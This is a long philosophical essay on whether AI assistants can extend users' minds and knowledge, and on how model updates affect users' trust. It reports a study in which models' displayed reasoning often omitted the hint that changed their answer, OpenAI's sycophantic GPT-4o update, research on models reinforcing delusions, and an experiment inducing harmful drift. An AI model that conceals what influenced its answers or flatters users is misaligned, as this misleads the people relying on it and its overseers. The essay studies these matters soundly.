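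People learn when to doubt their memory through a lifetime of correction, which is harder for an assistant to match. When a friend corrects Inga about a date, she may remember the right one and trust her memory for dates a little less. When a user corrects an assistant, it may save a note, but the model's weights do not change during the conversation, so it can make a similar mistake the next day. The user can still become warier, but then the doubt comes from the user's own scrutiny, which makes it harder to argue that the assistant is part of the user's mind.

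### Clark's dilemma about checking

One of the trust-and-glue conditions is that a person automatically endorses the information they retrieve from a tool, which conflicts with the care that responsible belief seems to require. Clark presents this as a dilemma. If Otto treats the notebook as something to check, it looks like outside equipment rather than part of his mind. If he doesn't, it looks unable to give him knowledge, on theories that require knowledge to come from his own ability. On this argument, Otto could have an extended mind or extended knowledge, but not both.

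Clark thinks Pritchard hid the problem by changing the story. In Pritchard's version, Otto gradually realizes that his memory is failing and deliberately adopts the notebook to make up for it, which shows how much he cares about having true beliefs. Clark says that he and Chalmers left this out on purpose. People rarely think about their biological memory as a process, so the more Otto thinks about his notebook, the less it resembles memory.

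His solution is that the brain does the checking without the person's involvement. He relies on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and adjusts when its predictions fail. In this theory, the brain also estimates, without the person noticing, how reliable each source of information is in the circumstances. For example, it gives less weight to sight in fog than on a clear day.

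Clark illustrates the idea by altering another of Pritchard's examples, in which Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Clark supposes that the helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp could notice that his plans go wrong on Wednesdays and decide to ignore the thermometer on those days. But Clark also describes Temp2, who never notices the problem. Her brain comes to associate signs that it is Wednesday with bad readings, and she pays no attention to the thermometer that day. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, her brain would slowly adjust. Similarly, Otto's brain could learn to give his notebook as much weight as a clear memory, or to stop doing so, without Otto ever considering whether to trust it.

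The example is awkward because the helper still makes Temp2's beliefs true on the other days, and Clark himself says that the temperature is tracking Temp. An ordinary thermometer that sticks in damp weather would be a better example. With that change, Clark shows that a person can be sensitive to a tool's reliability without inspecting the tool or thinking about it, and some theories of knowledge require only that sensitivity.

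However, Temp2's brain can learn only because something goes wrong on Wednesdays. Clark's solution therefore offers little protection against errors that never cause the user trouble, such as a false date for a treaty. Palermos's account of integration has the same weakness.

Clark sees a use for conscious checking. Someone whose calculator shows a number far from their rough estimate can ask whether the calculator is faulty or they pressed the wrong key. People can also teach one another to question their sources, which no unconscious process could do. He accepts that most new tools call for such care at first, but says that as long as people are consciously careful with a tool, this counts against regarding it as part of the mind.

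### Extension by degrees

In *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind* (2020), the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer says he thinks internet users have to keep checking what they find, and that the account of the extended mind should change to allow for this. He compares two museum workers with poor memories who look up historical events on their phones during conversations. Gotto repeats whatever the first search result says. Sgotto looks through the results and judges which site is most trustworthy before answering, which takes a while. Gotto satisfies Clark's later list of conditions, so on that account the web is part of his mind. Sgotto doesn't satisfy them, because he endorses nothing automatically, even though he is the one using the web responsibly.

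One objection is that we don't ask people to check their memories like this, so parity should excuse Gotto too. Schwengerer's reply resembles Sterelny's worry about tampering. Someone can write a new address in Otto's notebook in a few seconds, but planting a belief in someone's brain takes much more work. Web pages and search rankings are also easy to manipulate, and a careful person takes such differences into account. This reply is good because it would apply equally to a brain that strangers could edit.

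Schwengerer then adopts a view from Richard Heersmink on which a tool can be more or less integrated into someone's thinking. It depends on eight features:

- how information flows between the person and the tool
- how often the person uses it
- how lasting the relationship is
- how far the person trusts the information
- how effortless the tool is to use
- how easy its information is to understand
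- how closely it is tailored to the person
- how much it changes what the person can do

Sgotto scores low on trust and fairly low on ease, but he uses the web constantly and can do things with it that he couldn't do otherwise. Schwengerer concludes that the web may still be integrated into his thinking to a considerable degree.

Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, doubt that lowering trust is enough, because other features on the list can also mislead people. Personalised search results may be biased towards what the user already thinks, and people tend to judge information as truer when it is easier to process. Smart and Clowes suggest that a person should first find out whether a system is reliable for a certain purpose, and can then accept its answers automatically, much as people stop checking up on a friend once they know the friend is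 trustworthy.

They also complain that philosophers assume the internet is unreliable without testing it. They put ten history questions to Google, and as far as they could tell it answered all of them correctly, though they admit that ten is far too few to generalise from. They also repeated a search about what happened to the dinosaurs, which had given the writer Michael Lynch a creationist page in about 2016. In October 2020 the top answer described a mass extinction 65.5 million years ago. The change is reassuring about Google, but it is a problem for their own proposal, because a check made one year may not hold the next. They acknowledge that variable reliability would be a reason to keep verifying the results.

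Schwengerer (2021), in *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues*, answers that tailoring and ease affect what people believe only by making them trust the tool more, so a person who keeps trust at the right level could score high on everything else. He admits that how to do this in practice is an open challenge. In later work, he argues that user-friendly design is also manipulation-friendly because it influences people's judgements about what to trust. He accepts Smart and Clowes's earlier stage of scrutiny but thinks people must also adjust their care as they go. This can mean checking less as well as more, since someone who doubts everything in Wikipedia misses many true beliefs.

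Schwengerer convincingly describes a careful user whose thinking is closely tied to the web, but he doesn't show that Sgotto knew anything before looking it up. Stored belief requires trust, and the other seven features in Schwengerer's account cannot make up for its absence. If Sgotto still has to decide whether to accept a claim when he reads it, he did not already believe it. The account supports extended cognition, but Sgotto's knowledge begins only when he has finished checking.

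### Whether a well-used language model is only consulted

Margondai and colleagues apply the conflict to language models. They argue that a tool extends a person's mind only if the person automatically endorses its output, and that people should not do this with a language model because its stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. They conclude that a well-used model is, strictly speaking, "consulted, not extended".

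This conclusion fits what we would say about a doctor who asks a model for possible diagnoses and checks each against the patient's notes. But the condition is that people endorse the output automatically, whether or not they should. A careless doctor who accepts every suggestion therefore meets it, so the model could be part of her mind but not of her more careful colleague's. This is strange, but a supporter of the extended mind can accept it, since a bad memory is also part of a mind. It also means we can't tell whether a tool extends someone's mind from how well they use it.

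The argument also applies better to beliefs than to cognitive processes. Someone who plans a speech with an assistant can be thinking with it even if she accepts none of its suggestions without checking them.

Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. On their account of it, an AI system can extend someone's abilities without the person automatically endorsing its output. AI extenders differ from notebooks and calculators because they adapt to their users and can do much more by themselves. Because of these differences, users may lose their own abilities, become dependent on the system, or be manipulated through it. The idea is useful for studying what people and AI systems can do together, but it leaves open what the person knows, because someone's abilities can grow while they remain unable to tell the system's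 good answers from its bad ones.

### Keeping AI noticeable

People may stop noticing a tool without having any idea how it works, as many do with a phone's navigation app. This transparency in use is easily confused with understanding the tool.

Designers generally try to make tools that people can use without noticing them, but Wheeler (2018), in *The Reappearing Tool*, argues that AI-equipped tools should make us reconsider that aim. One reason is that image-recognition systems can make mistakes that no person would make, such as failing to recognise an obvious car after someone has subtly altered the picture. A user who has stopped noticing the system may believe its mistake. In a later paper, *Entre la transparence et l'intrusion des machines intelligentes*, Wheeler (2023) looks for a way of encountering smart machines in which they remain noticeable without constantly getting in the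 way.

Naeem and Hauser (2024) argue in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that people can use AI transparently, without noticing the tool, and still believe responsibly. They imagine EarSpeak, a wearable device that uses an earpiece to name the objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year. She no longer notices the voice and, if asked, would say she was simply aware of a door ahead.

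Amna bought an early version that failed to detect doors, so she kept bumping into them. She could never relax her attention enough to use it transparently, and she sent it back. Naeem and Hauser infer that many unreliable tools will never become transparent, because their users are too busy guarding against mistakes.

They then suppose that Amna can't return the device. She makes a rule to believe EarSpeak when it names something and to conclude nothing from its silence. In time the rule becomes a habit, and she uses the device without noticing it. The device is still faulty, but her way of using it is reliable. This distinction also applies to AI assistants. For example, someone might rely on an assistant to improve their grammar but never for legal references.

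For harder cases, Naeem and Hauser appeal to epistemic integration and describe two ways a person can become able to notice a tool's failures. One is to learn how the tool works and when it tends to fail, although this is difficult when even its designers cannot explain it. The other is to use the tool for so long that its results become closely connected to the person's other beliefs, so that a failure would stand out. For example, if Saira knows there is a table in her kitchen and EarSpeak is silent in front of it, she suddenly pays attention to the device. Similarly, a person who glimpses a lion in a dark city street immediately distrusts their eyes.

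These defences depend on what the user already knows. Naeem and Hauser imagine Faiza, who asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from sunlight. But she would have no reason to object to the answer that they get it by eating certain rocks. Naeem and Hauser accept that chatbots covering every subject are difficult for the general public to integrate. They recommend that experts use expert systems, that devices report confidence levels, and that a failing device shut down in an obvious way instead of offering its best guess.

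### A fault that appears once in a hundred uses

Naeem and Hauser also suppose that EarSpeak develops a fault and fails to identify one table in every hundred. Amna's solution doesn't work here, because the failures follow no pattern that she could turn into a rule. When the device is silent, she can't tell whether there is no table or the device has missed one.

Such a fault could escape notice for a long time. If each table has an independent 1% chance of going undetected, the chance that Saira meets 100 tables without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. She would have to meet about 300 tables to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. This assumes that she notices every failure, which is reasonable when she walks into the table. If she noticed only one failure in ten, she would have to meet about 3,000 tables to have a 95% chance of noticing one. In another version of the fault, EarSpeak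 calls tables desks, and she might never find out.

Naeem and Hauser could reply that she doesn't need to. Epistemic integration requires her to notice when the process becomes unreliable, and a process that is right 99 times out of 100 is still reliable. They similarly call rare errors caused by altered road signs regrettable but compatible with a generally reliable process. On this view, Saira can know that there is a table in front of her, and when EarSpeak is wrong she merely has a false belief, as people with good eyesight sometimes do.

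That seems right about tables. It is less reassuring for a pharmacist who checks 200 prescriptions a day with an assistant that has the same error rate, because the assistant will get two wrong on an average day. The pharmacist may count as knowing that most of the others are right, but she also needs to find those two, and epistemic integration doesn't ensure that she will.

Wheeler's proposal doesn't help much with this fault either. If EarSpeak constantly reminded Saira of its presence, she would pay more attention to its silence but learn no more from it. She would still need her cane to find the table it hadn't mentioned. Keeping AI noticeable therefore protects people only if they have another source of evidence and the reminder prompts them to use it. Naeem and Hauser concede that AI systems prone to many subtle errors should remain noticeable, so on the systems that matter most here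 they are closer to Wheeler than their title suggests.

There is also a dispute about whether a tool can be part of the mind if its design makes users notice it. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, reject the idea that a tool must be transparent in use, meaning that the user doesn't notice it, to be part of someone's mind. If they are right, an assistant that keeps drawing attention to itself could still be part of its user's mind, and its errors could still be the user's own.

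### Trust based on a track record

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a view about computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They argued that a scientist can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. The view is appealing partly because a testing team could find in an afternoon a fault that one person may need years to discover.

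They named several ways to establish this. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can test whether the results hold up when the assumptions change slightly. They can also look at the history of similar simulations, including the failures, and draw on the judgement of experts in the field. None of this requires anyone to follow the whole computation. People trust weather forecasts for much the same reasons, even though hardly anyone could explain how a particular forecast was produced.

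A tester could examine an AI assistant in similar ways, by asking it questions with known answers, rewording them to see whether the answers change, and having specialists review the results. If the tester checks 300 suitable answers and finds no mistakes, an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely, by the same arithmetic as for Saira's tables. The tester can do this before anybody relies on the assistant and share the result with everyone who uses it.

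A record like this is a very good answer to the objection from opacity, but it has limits. It covers only the kinds of question in the test, and a user may not realise that their own question is of a different kind. It applies to the system as tested, which may have changed since. It also gives an error rate without identifying the errors, so the pharmacist would know to expect two mistakes a day but not where to look for them.

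It is also unclear whether a system's record can justify the trust of a user who has never heard of it. A record of TrueTemp's implant would have been excellent, yet most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a proposal by Andrea Ferrario that addresses this problem. On his account, users are justified in trusting a system if their way of assessing it is reliable, so that they tend to trust systems that deserve it. A user who trusts an excellent system because of independent test results could meet this standard, but one who trusts the same system because its prose is fluent could not.

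Karnatak and colleagues say that reliance on AI in high-stakes professional work is warranted only if the system makes the limits of its competence clear, lets users inspect and contest its output, and treats users and the people affected as having knowledge worth considering. They offer this as a standard to aim for and have not turned it into a tested measure. Requiring inspection for knowledge in general would be too strong, because Inga couldn't meet that requirement for her own memory. The requirement makes more sense as part of professional responsibility. A lawyer who submits a citation to a court must be able to show that the case exists, however reliable the assistant has been.

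### Displayed reasoning as a reason to believe

Many assistants now display reasoning before or alongside an answer. Reading it lets users see how the assistant reached the answer only if the displayed reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint. It did about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, the displayed reasoning gave grounds for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

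These models are no longer current, and the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The result also depends on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported later in 2025 that displayed reasoning was much more informative when a hint was too complicated for the model to use without writing out the steps. Displayed reasoning may therefore show a long calculation fairly well but leave out a simple influence, such as the user's obvious wish for a particular answer.

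People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they believe things, and we don't conclude that they know nothing. By the same reasoning, a user can gain knowledge from an otherwise reliable system even if its account of how it produced an answer is inaccurate, although the inaccuracy does affect what the user can treat as a reason.

Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant whether she can take a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets, and mentions that she is sure it's fine. The assistant says yes and displays reasoning about doses and interactions. If she were a pharmacist, she could check each step against what she knows. It wouldn't matter whether those steps had produced the answer, because a sound argument is a good reason to believe its conclusion wherever it came from. She would still need to consider what the reasoning left out, because a one-sided argument can consist entirely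 of true statements.

But Nadia isn't a pharmacist and can't check the steps. For her, the passage is evidence only that the assistant reached its answer by weighing medical considerations, and the Anthropic experiment shows that this inference can be wrong. The answer might have depended on her saying she was sure. Citations have a similar weakness. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a citation helps users only if they can determine whether the source supports the specific claim. If Nadia opens the leaflet that came with her tablets and finds the painkiller listed as safe, she has a reason to believe the answer that doesn't depend on how the assistant produced it.

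## Records of AI systems that change while people rely on them

An AI assistant may answer the same question differently next week because its developer has changed it without changing its name, whereas a printed leaflet about painkillers will still contain the same words. Developers list many of these changes in public notices, which give dates and sometimes reasons.

### What developers' notices record

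In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it altered the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked GPT-4o for advice about a quarrel on Wednesday, Saturday, Monday morning and the following Wednesday could have consulted three different systems.

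OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes, the company described the model as "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", which if anything gave users who read the entry less reason to be careful.

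On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when accuracy matters more than speed. For 25 days, people who had chosen extended thinking got less of it than before. OpenAI restored the setting and explained the mistake on 4 February, and the log has no earlier entry about it.

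OpenAI can also change an assistant's behaviour by changing only its instructions, as it did on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Other updates affect memory. One in September 2024 was meant to make GPT-4o better at storing the key parts of a conversation, so a remark that led it to save a note that month might not have done so in August. The newer background process, called dreaming, rewrites existing notes.

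Companies sometimes remove a model from their apps. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its programming tool Codex on 14 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' notices. The model remained available through the API, which lets developers' own software send questions to it. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explained beforehand that people who used the apps would have to switch to something else. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically moved users' existing conversations to newer models.

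People can miss a change of model. On OpenAI's forum, a user called ShaggyBeats complained in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?* that the "5.5" options above the lowest reasoning level had been switched to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without warning. Someone replied, citing OpenAI's help pages, that the Medium, High and Extra High options did run GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans. One complaint doesn't show how many people were confused, but it suggests that a label can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

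The same name can also cover different systems on the same day, so two people comparing what "GPT-6" told them may have used different systems. According to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on 29 October 2026 for users on its Free and Go plans and those not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

### How much the answers change

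In an early attempt to measure changes in AI systems, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. Both models had changed considerably, and they had become much worse on some tasks. ChatLog, an earlier project that the paper cites, had found mostly shifts of under 5% on common tests, so the size of the change depends a good deal on what one measures.

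Part of any difference between versions is noise, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Kaplan argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that researchers have often ignored this noise. He proposes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model to measure how much they differ. The closest published counterpart he cites is from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

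Those models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still matters. If a system is asked each question twice and gives conflicting answers to 7% of questions that have a single right answer, at least 3.5% of its answers are wrong, because at least one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong. If two versions give different answers to 8% of such questions, most of those differences may have nothing to do with the update.

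*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change in how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers used 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccines and delusions of grandeur, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or pushing back. Tests of ChatGPT-5 two months apart, through the same API name, gave opposite results for the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour.

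The August 2025 figures came from an earlier run of SpiralBench, the automated test they had adapted, so differences in procedure may explain part of the reversal. OpenAI also updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, which may explain some of it too. Whatever the cause, a researcher who relied on the name alone would have thought both tests examined the same system.

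Kirgis and colleagues also found that tests through the API do not reliably show how a model behaves for ordinary users. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. A test record can therefore be out of date and also describe a system that the user has never used.

A change to a model may not show up in its answers at first. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and gradually increased the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would, for example, seek extra resources for itself or comply with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and a difference appeared only at 90%. When he switched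 the reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

Kaplan deliberately induced this drift in a small model and didn't test factual accuracy. But the experiment gives a reason to take changes in thinking time seriously, because two versions might give the same answers at one thinking-time setting and different answers at another, and the provider can change the setting.

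### Memories rewritten overnight

Under the epistemic parity principle, we imagine the same kind of change inside the head. Ruben has an ordinary memory, except that on some nights a technician rewrites a few of his memories while he sleeps. She usually makes them more accurate but sometimes makes mistakes. In the morning, all his memories are equally clear and none feels new. For the comparison to be fair, her error rate must match that of the developer's updates, and Ruben, like a typical user, must know that changes happen but not when they happen or what they affect.

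Ruben's passport expires in May. The table shows three things the technician might do, and assumes he had a good memory of the date unless stated otherwise.

| What happens overnight | Did he know the date before? | Does he know it in the morning? | What if he learns that she rewrote some memories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She changes "May" to "August" by mistake | Yes | No, his belief is false | He has a defeater, which may lead him to check the passport |
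| He had misread the date as August, and she changes it to "May" | No, his belief was false | Doubtful, though his belief is now true | A vague report gives him a defeater, but a full one could give him knowledge |
| She changes other memories and leaves this one alone | Yes | Yes, unless she could easily have spoiled this one too | A vague report gives him a defeater, though nothing happened to this memory |

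The corrected memory is the hardest to judge. If the technician works from his passport and rarely miscopies a date, his new belief is true and safe. But he seems to fail the ability condition, because he did nothing to bring this about. He can still compare the date with his other memories, as the man with the Memoraid can. Many people would hesitate to say that he knows the date, so the principle doesn't settle the case. If the technician leaves a note saying that she checked his passport and corrected the month, he can know the date as people know things from a trustworthy witness.

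If she leaves the date alone, whether he still knows when his passport expires depends on what else she was doing. He does if she only worked on song lyrics. If she was scrambling dates and missed this one by chance, he is in the same position as Otto with his tampered notebook.

An honest but vague announcement can therefore take away knowledge that the update left intact. This is a problem for AI assistants because vague announcements are common. Between 22 January and 16 March 2026, OpenAI recorded four changes to the Instant models in ChatGPT. The entries mostly describe tone and clarity. In the 3 March entry, OpenAI promised more accurate answers but didn't identify which answers had changed. A notice more plausibly weakens a user's reasons for trusting an answer in proportion to how often updates change answers of that kind. If any mention of an update were a full defeater, ChatGPT's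 users would have to re-establish those reasons every couple of weeks. Updates often change tone but may very rarely change the answer to a question about a well-known date. Users would need measurements to know how rarely, and the ones above are mostly about other things.

### A dosage question in five versions

An update can threaten knowledge even if nobody tampers with a stored note. Suppose Daniel asks an assistant how many tablets of a certain painkiller an adult can take in a day. The right answer is eight. The developer has released five successive versions of the assistant under one name. Versions 1, 2, 4 and 5 answer "eight" however the user words the question, and version 3 answers "twelve". Daniel asks while version 4 is running, reads "eight", and believes it.

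If his method was to ask version 4, his belief is safe, because he would have got the right answer in every similar situation. If his method was to ask the assistant, the similar situations include some in which version 3 answers and he comes to believe that he can take twelve. If he was equally likely to reach any of the five versions, he had a one in five chance of being wrong, so his belief could easily have been false.

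But the five versions may not be equally likely. Suppose version 3 ran for only four days in a year, about as long as the flattering version of GPT-4o. Someone who asked on a random day would have about a 1.1% chance (4/365) of reaching it. This figure doesn't settle whether Daniel's belief is safe, because safety depends on what could easily have happened to him. If he asked the morning after the developer withdrew version 3, he could easily have asked the evening before, so his belief could be unsafe even though the answer he got was true. The same answer could give him a safe belief several months later, when much would have had to be different for him to reach version 3.

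Holding the version fixed has some merit. A man who weighs himself on new scales can know his weight even if the scales he threw out last week were faulty. Version 3 might seem similarly irrelevant to what the user learns from its replacement.

The comparison leaves out that the man replaced the scales himself. Suppose his wife owns two sets that look identical, one of them faulty, and puts out one or the other each morning. On a day when he happens to stand on the good set, most people would hesitate to say that he knows his weight. Daniel is more like this man, since he didn't choose version 4, couldn't tell it from version 3, and may never have heard that there were versions.

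The right description of the method therefore depends on who controls the version. A hospital's programmer can have its software send every question through the API to one dated version of a model, and switch to another only after testing it. For her, the method is to ask that version. When GPT-5.5 was retired, developers could still use it through the API, but users of the apps could not. For someone like Daniel, "ask the assistant" is the better description, as long as we count only versions that could easily have been running when he asked. This fits the test that seemed best for Otto's notebook, which held fixed the store and how it takes in information but let its contents vary. How an assistant takes in information includes how its developer updates it.

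Even the programmer can't hold everything fixed. If her dated model answers "twelve" in three runs out of a hundred, those runs belong to the same method as the one that happened to give her the correct answer, "eight". Whether a 3% risk of error makes her belief unsafe is a matter of degree, and a strict standard would be reasonable for a question about dosage.

Asking every month would protect Daniel better than asking only once, because he could see the answers conflict. If version 3 was running one of the times he asked, he would see "twelve" where he had seen "eight", which would give him a reason to doubt both answers and read the leaflet.

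### Beliefs that change without the believer noticing

Once Daniel has read the answer and remembers it, no software update can change what he believes. But if Nadia's note that a plumber serviced her boiler in March is one of her stored beliefs, then software that changes "March" to "May" while she is asleep also changes what she believes. Clark and Chalmers accept that beliefs can differ when only the notebooks differ, as with Otto and Twin Otto. Otto, however, writes his own notebook and carries it with him, while Nadia's note is on the computers of a company that decides what its software may do with it.

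The past-endorsement condition would soften this consequence. Nadia once accepted that the service was in March but never that it was in May, so on this condition the edit removes one of her beliefs without giving her another. But after the technician's mistake, Ruben does seem to wake up believing that his passport expires in August, since he would book a trip for July without checking the passport. If Ruben has the new belief, parity is a reason to think Nadia has hers too. A supporter of the extended mind must then either accept that a company can give people beliefs in their sleep or explain why past endorsement matters for Nadia but not for Ruben.

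The idea that Nadia's beliefs changed overnight isn't absurd. A stroke can take away someone's beliefs without their noticing, and nobody concludes that the beliefs were never theirs. However, the embedded view explains her case more simply. The software altered a record, she didn't notice, and she will form a false belief when she next consults it. This explains everything that goes wrong for her without assuming that her beliefs changed overnight.

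On either view, the provider has more control over what people have stored than the maker of a paper notebook ever had. Some people who use ChatGPT at work must give up a personal workspace when they join their organisation's. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (the Arabic edition of its release notes), the company gave them seven days to export their conversations and prepare for the move, and the organisation's administrators can't extend this period. OpenAI also says there that when certain business customers migrate a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, the original becomes read-only. Its owner can still consult it but can't correct it, and being able to correct a resource is part of what ties it to a person's thinking.

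### Drifting memories and public notices

A defender of extended knowledge can reply that biological memory changes too. People's memories of a childhood holiday shift as they retell the story, usually without their noticing, yet they still know a great deal about their own past. If unnoticed change ruled out knowledge, much of what people remember would not count as knowledge.

This shows that change alone isn't the problem, but updates differ from ordinary drift in memory. People's memories mostly drift slowly and separately, so someone who misremembers a holiday can be corrected by their sister. An update can change the answers that millions of people receive on the same day. If Nadia's husband checks a doubtful answer by asking the same assistant, he may get the same new error and take it as confirmation. Updates can also push everyone's answers in a direction that suits the developer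 or pleases users, as the thumbs-up ratings probably did in April 2025. People also tend to remember themselves in a good light, but they don't all develop the same bias at once.

The defender can also point out that notices and version records could restore epistemic integration. A notice could alert users to a loss of reliability if it reached them before they relied on the new version and specified which kinds of answer had changed. After the events of April 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That promise couldn't help in January 2026, when OpenAI unintentionally changed the Extended setting. Developers may also be unable to describe a deliberate change. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating this was still a research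 problem.

Users can't find out whether the assistant has changed by asking it. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. Otto had the same problem when he tried to use his notebook to check whether the notebook was reliable.

It would help more to ask the assistant the same questions, with known answers, after every update, and to repeat them on the same version to measure how much its answers vary by chance. A clinic could do this for dosages. Few individuals would, so most depend on developers to notice failures. This sometimes works. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week of its release, after automated monitoring found that more of its content was triggering flags. But if only the developer can notice that something is wrong, the user still isn't integrated with the system in the sense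 that Palermos requires.

Some philosophers of technology think that providers owe users more than information. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that anyone who disrupts a system that people are actively reasoning with must justify this in proportion to what the users lose. By their count, the retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected 800,000 people. Quartz (2026) reports that some of those users had started petitions to bring the model back and had called it a best friend. Bye and Kuhlmann object that institutions treated such reactions as a symptom of unhealthy attachment rather than as evidence of what people were losing.

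Their claim about justification is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the extended mind. They apply it even if the assistant is only scaffolding for a person's thinking. A library that reshelved all its books overnight would owe its readers an explanation, though the shelves aren't part of anyone's mind. The claim is still compatible with some abrupt changes. OpenAI was justified in withdrawing the flattering update first and explaining afterwards, because a month's notice would have left users for that month with a model that, by OpenAI's own account, could fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

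That excuse doesn't apply to planned retirements. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in its log for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Under Bye and Kuhlmann's standard, OpenAI would have to give a reason for these differences that takes account of how people were using each model. It would also have to give users enough time to ask the replacement their important questions while the old answers are still available for comparison.

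## Experiments on what people think they know with a tool at hand

People who don't notice that an assistant has changed may also not notice how much of what they seem to know comes from it. Psychologists began studying this with search engines, years before anyone could ask a chatbot a question. Their experiments test whether ordinary users can tell what they know unaided from what they can find, though the results can't settle whether Otto knew the museum's address before he looked it up.

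### Remembering where information is kept

The best-known early work is by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who published four experiments in 2011. Wegner had earlier proposed that couples and teams have a transactive memory, meaning that they divide up what to remember and keep track of who knows what. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* gives the example of a husband who asks his wife when a friend's birthday is. Sparrow and her colleagues thought people had come to rely on the internet in place of such a partner.

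In one experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected it to save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another, the computer showed the name of the folder where it had saved each statement, and participants remembered the folders better than the statements.

In a different experiment, which later failed to replicate, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. People name a colour more slowly when the word's meaning distracts them, and participants were especially slow with words such as "Google" after hard questions. Sparrow and her colleagues inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

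Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 with 234 people, as part of a project that retested 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, which records replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 after the first round of data collection and 0.45 for both rounds together, so chance alone would often produce a difference as large as theirs. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and had given people a new number to memorise for each block of words, rather than for every word as in the original. She also thought the computer terms, chosen in 2006, were out of date.

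A Berlin study, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020), took account of these objections. It used new words that a separate group had rated as related to the internet, and no participant saw a word twice. After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to neutral ones. The data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. Yet when asked later, 57 of the 78 people who responded said they would normally look up a hard trivia question online. They evidently relied on the internet without thinking of it every time they were stuck.

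The Berlin study also identified problems in the original analysis. Sparrow's team gave conflicting figures for the number of participants, 46 and 69. One of the main results rested on only four words. Participants saw each word once after each set of questions, so a few slow responses could have produced the result.

Neither replication tested the recall experiments, which have held up better when repeated. Schooler and Storm (2021) again found that people remember deleted information better than saved information, but only if a practice round had shown them that the computer saved files reliably. This fits the idea that people can adjust how much they depend on a tool without studying how it works. However, the practice round showed only that the file would still be there, not that its contents were true.

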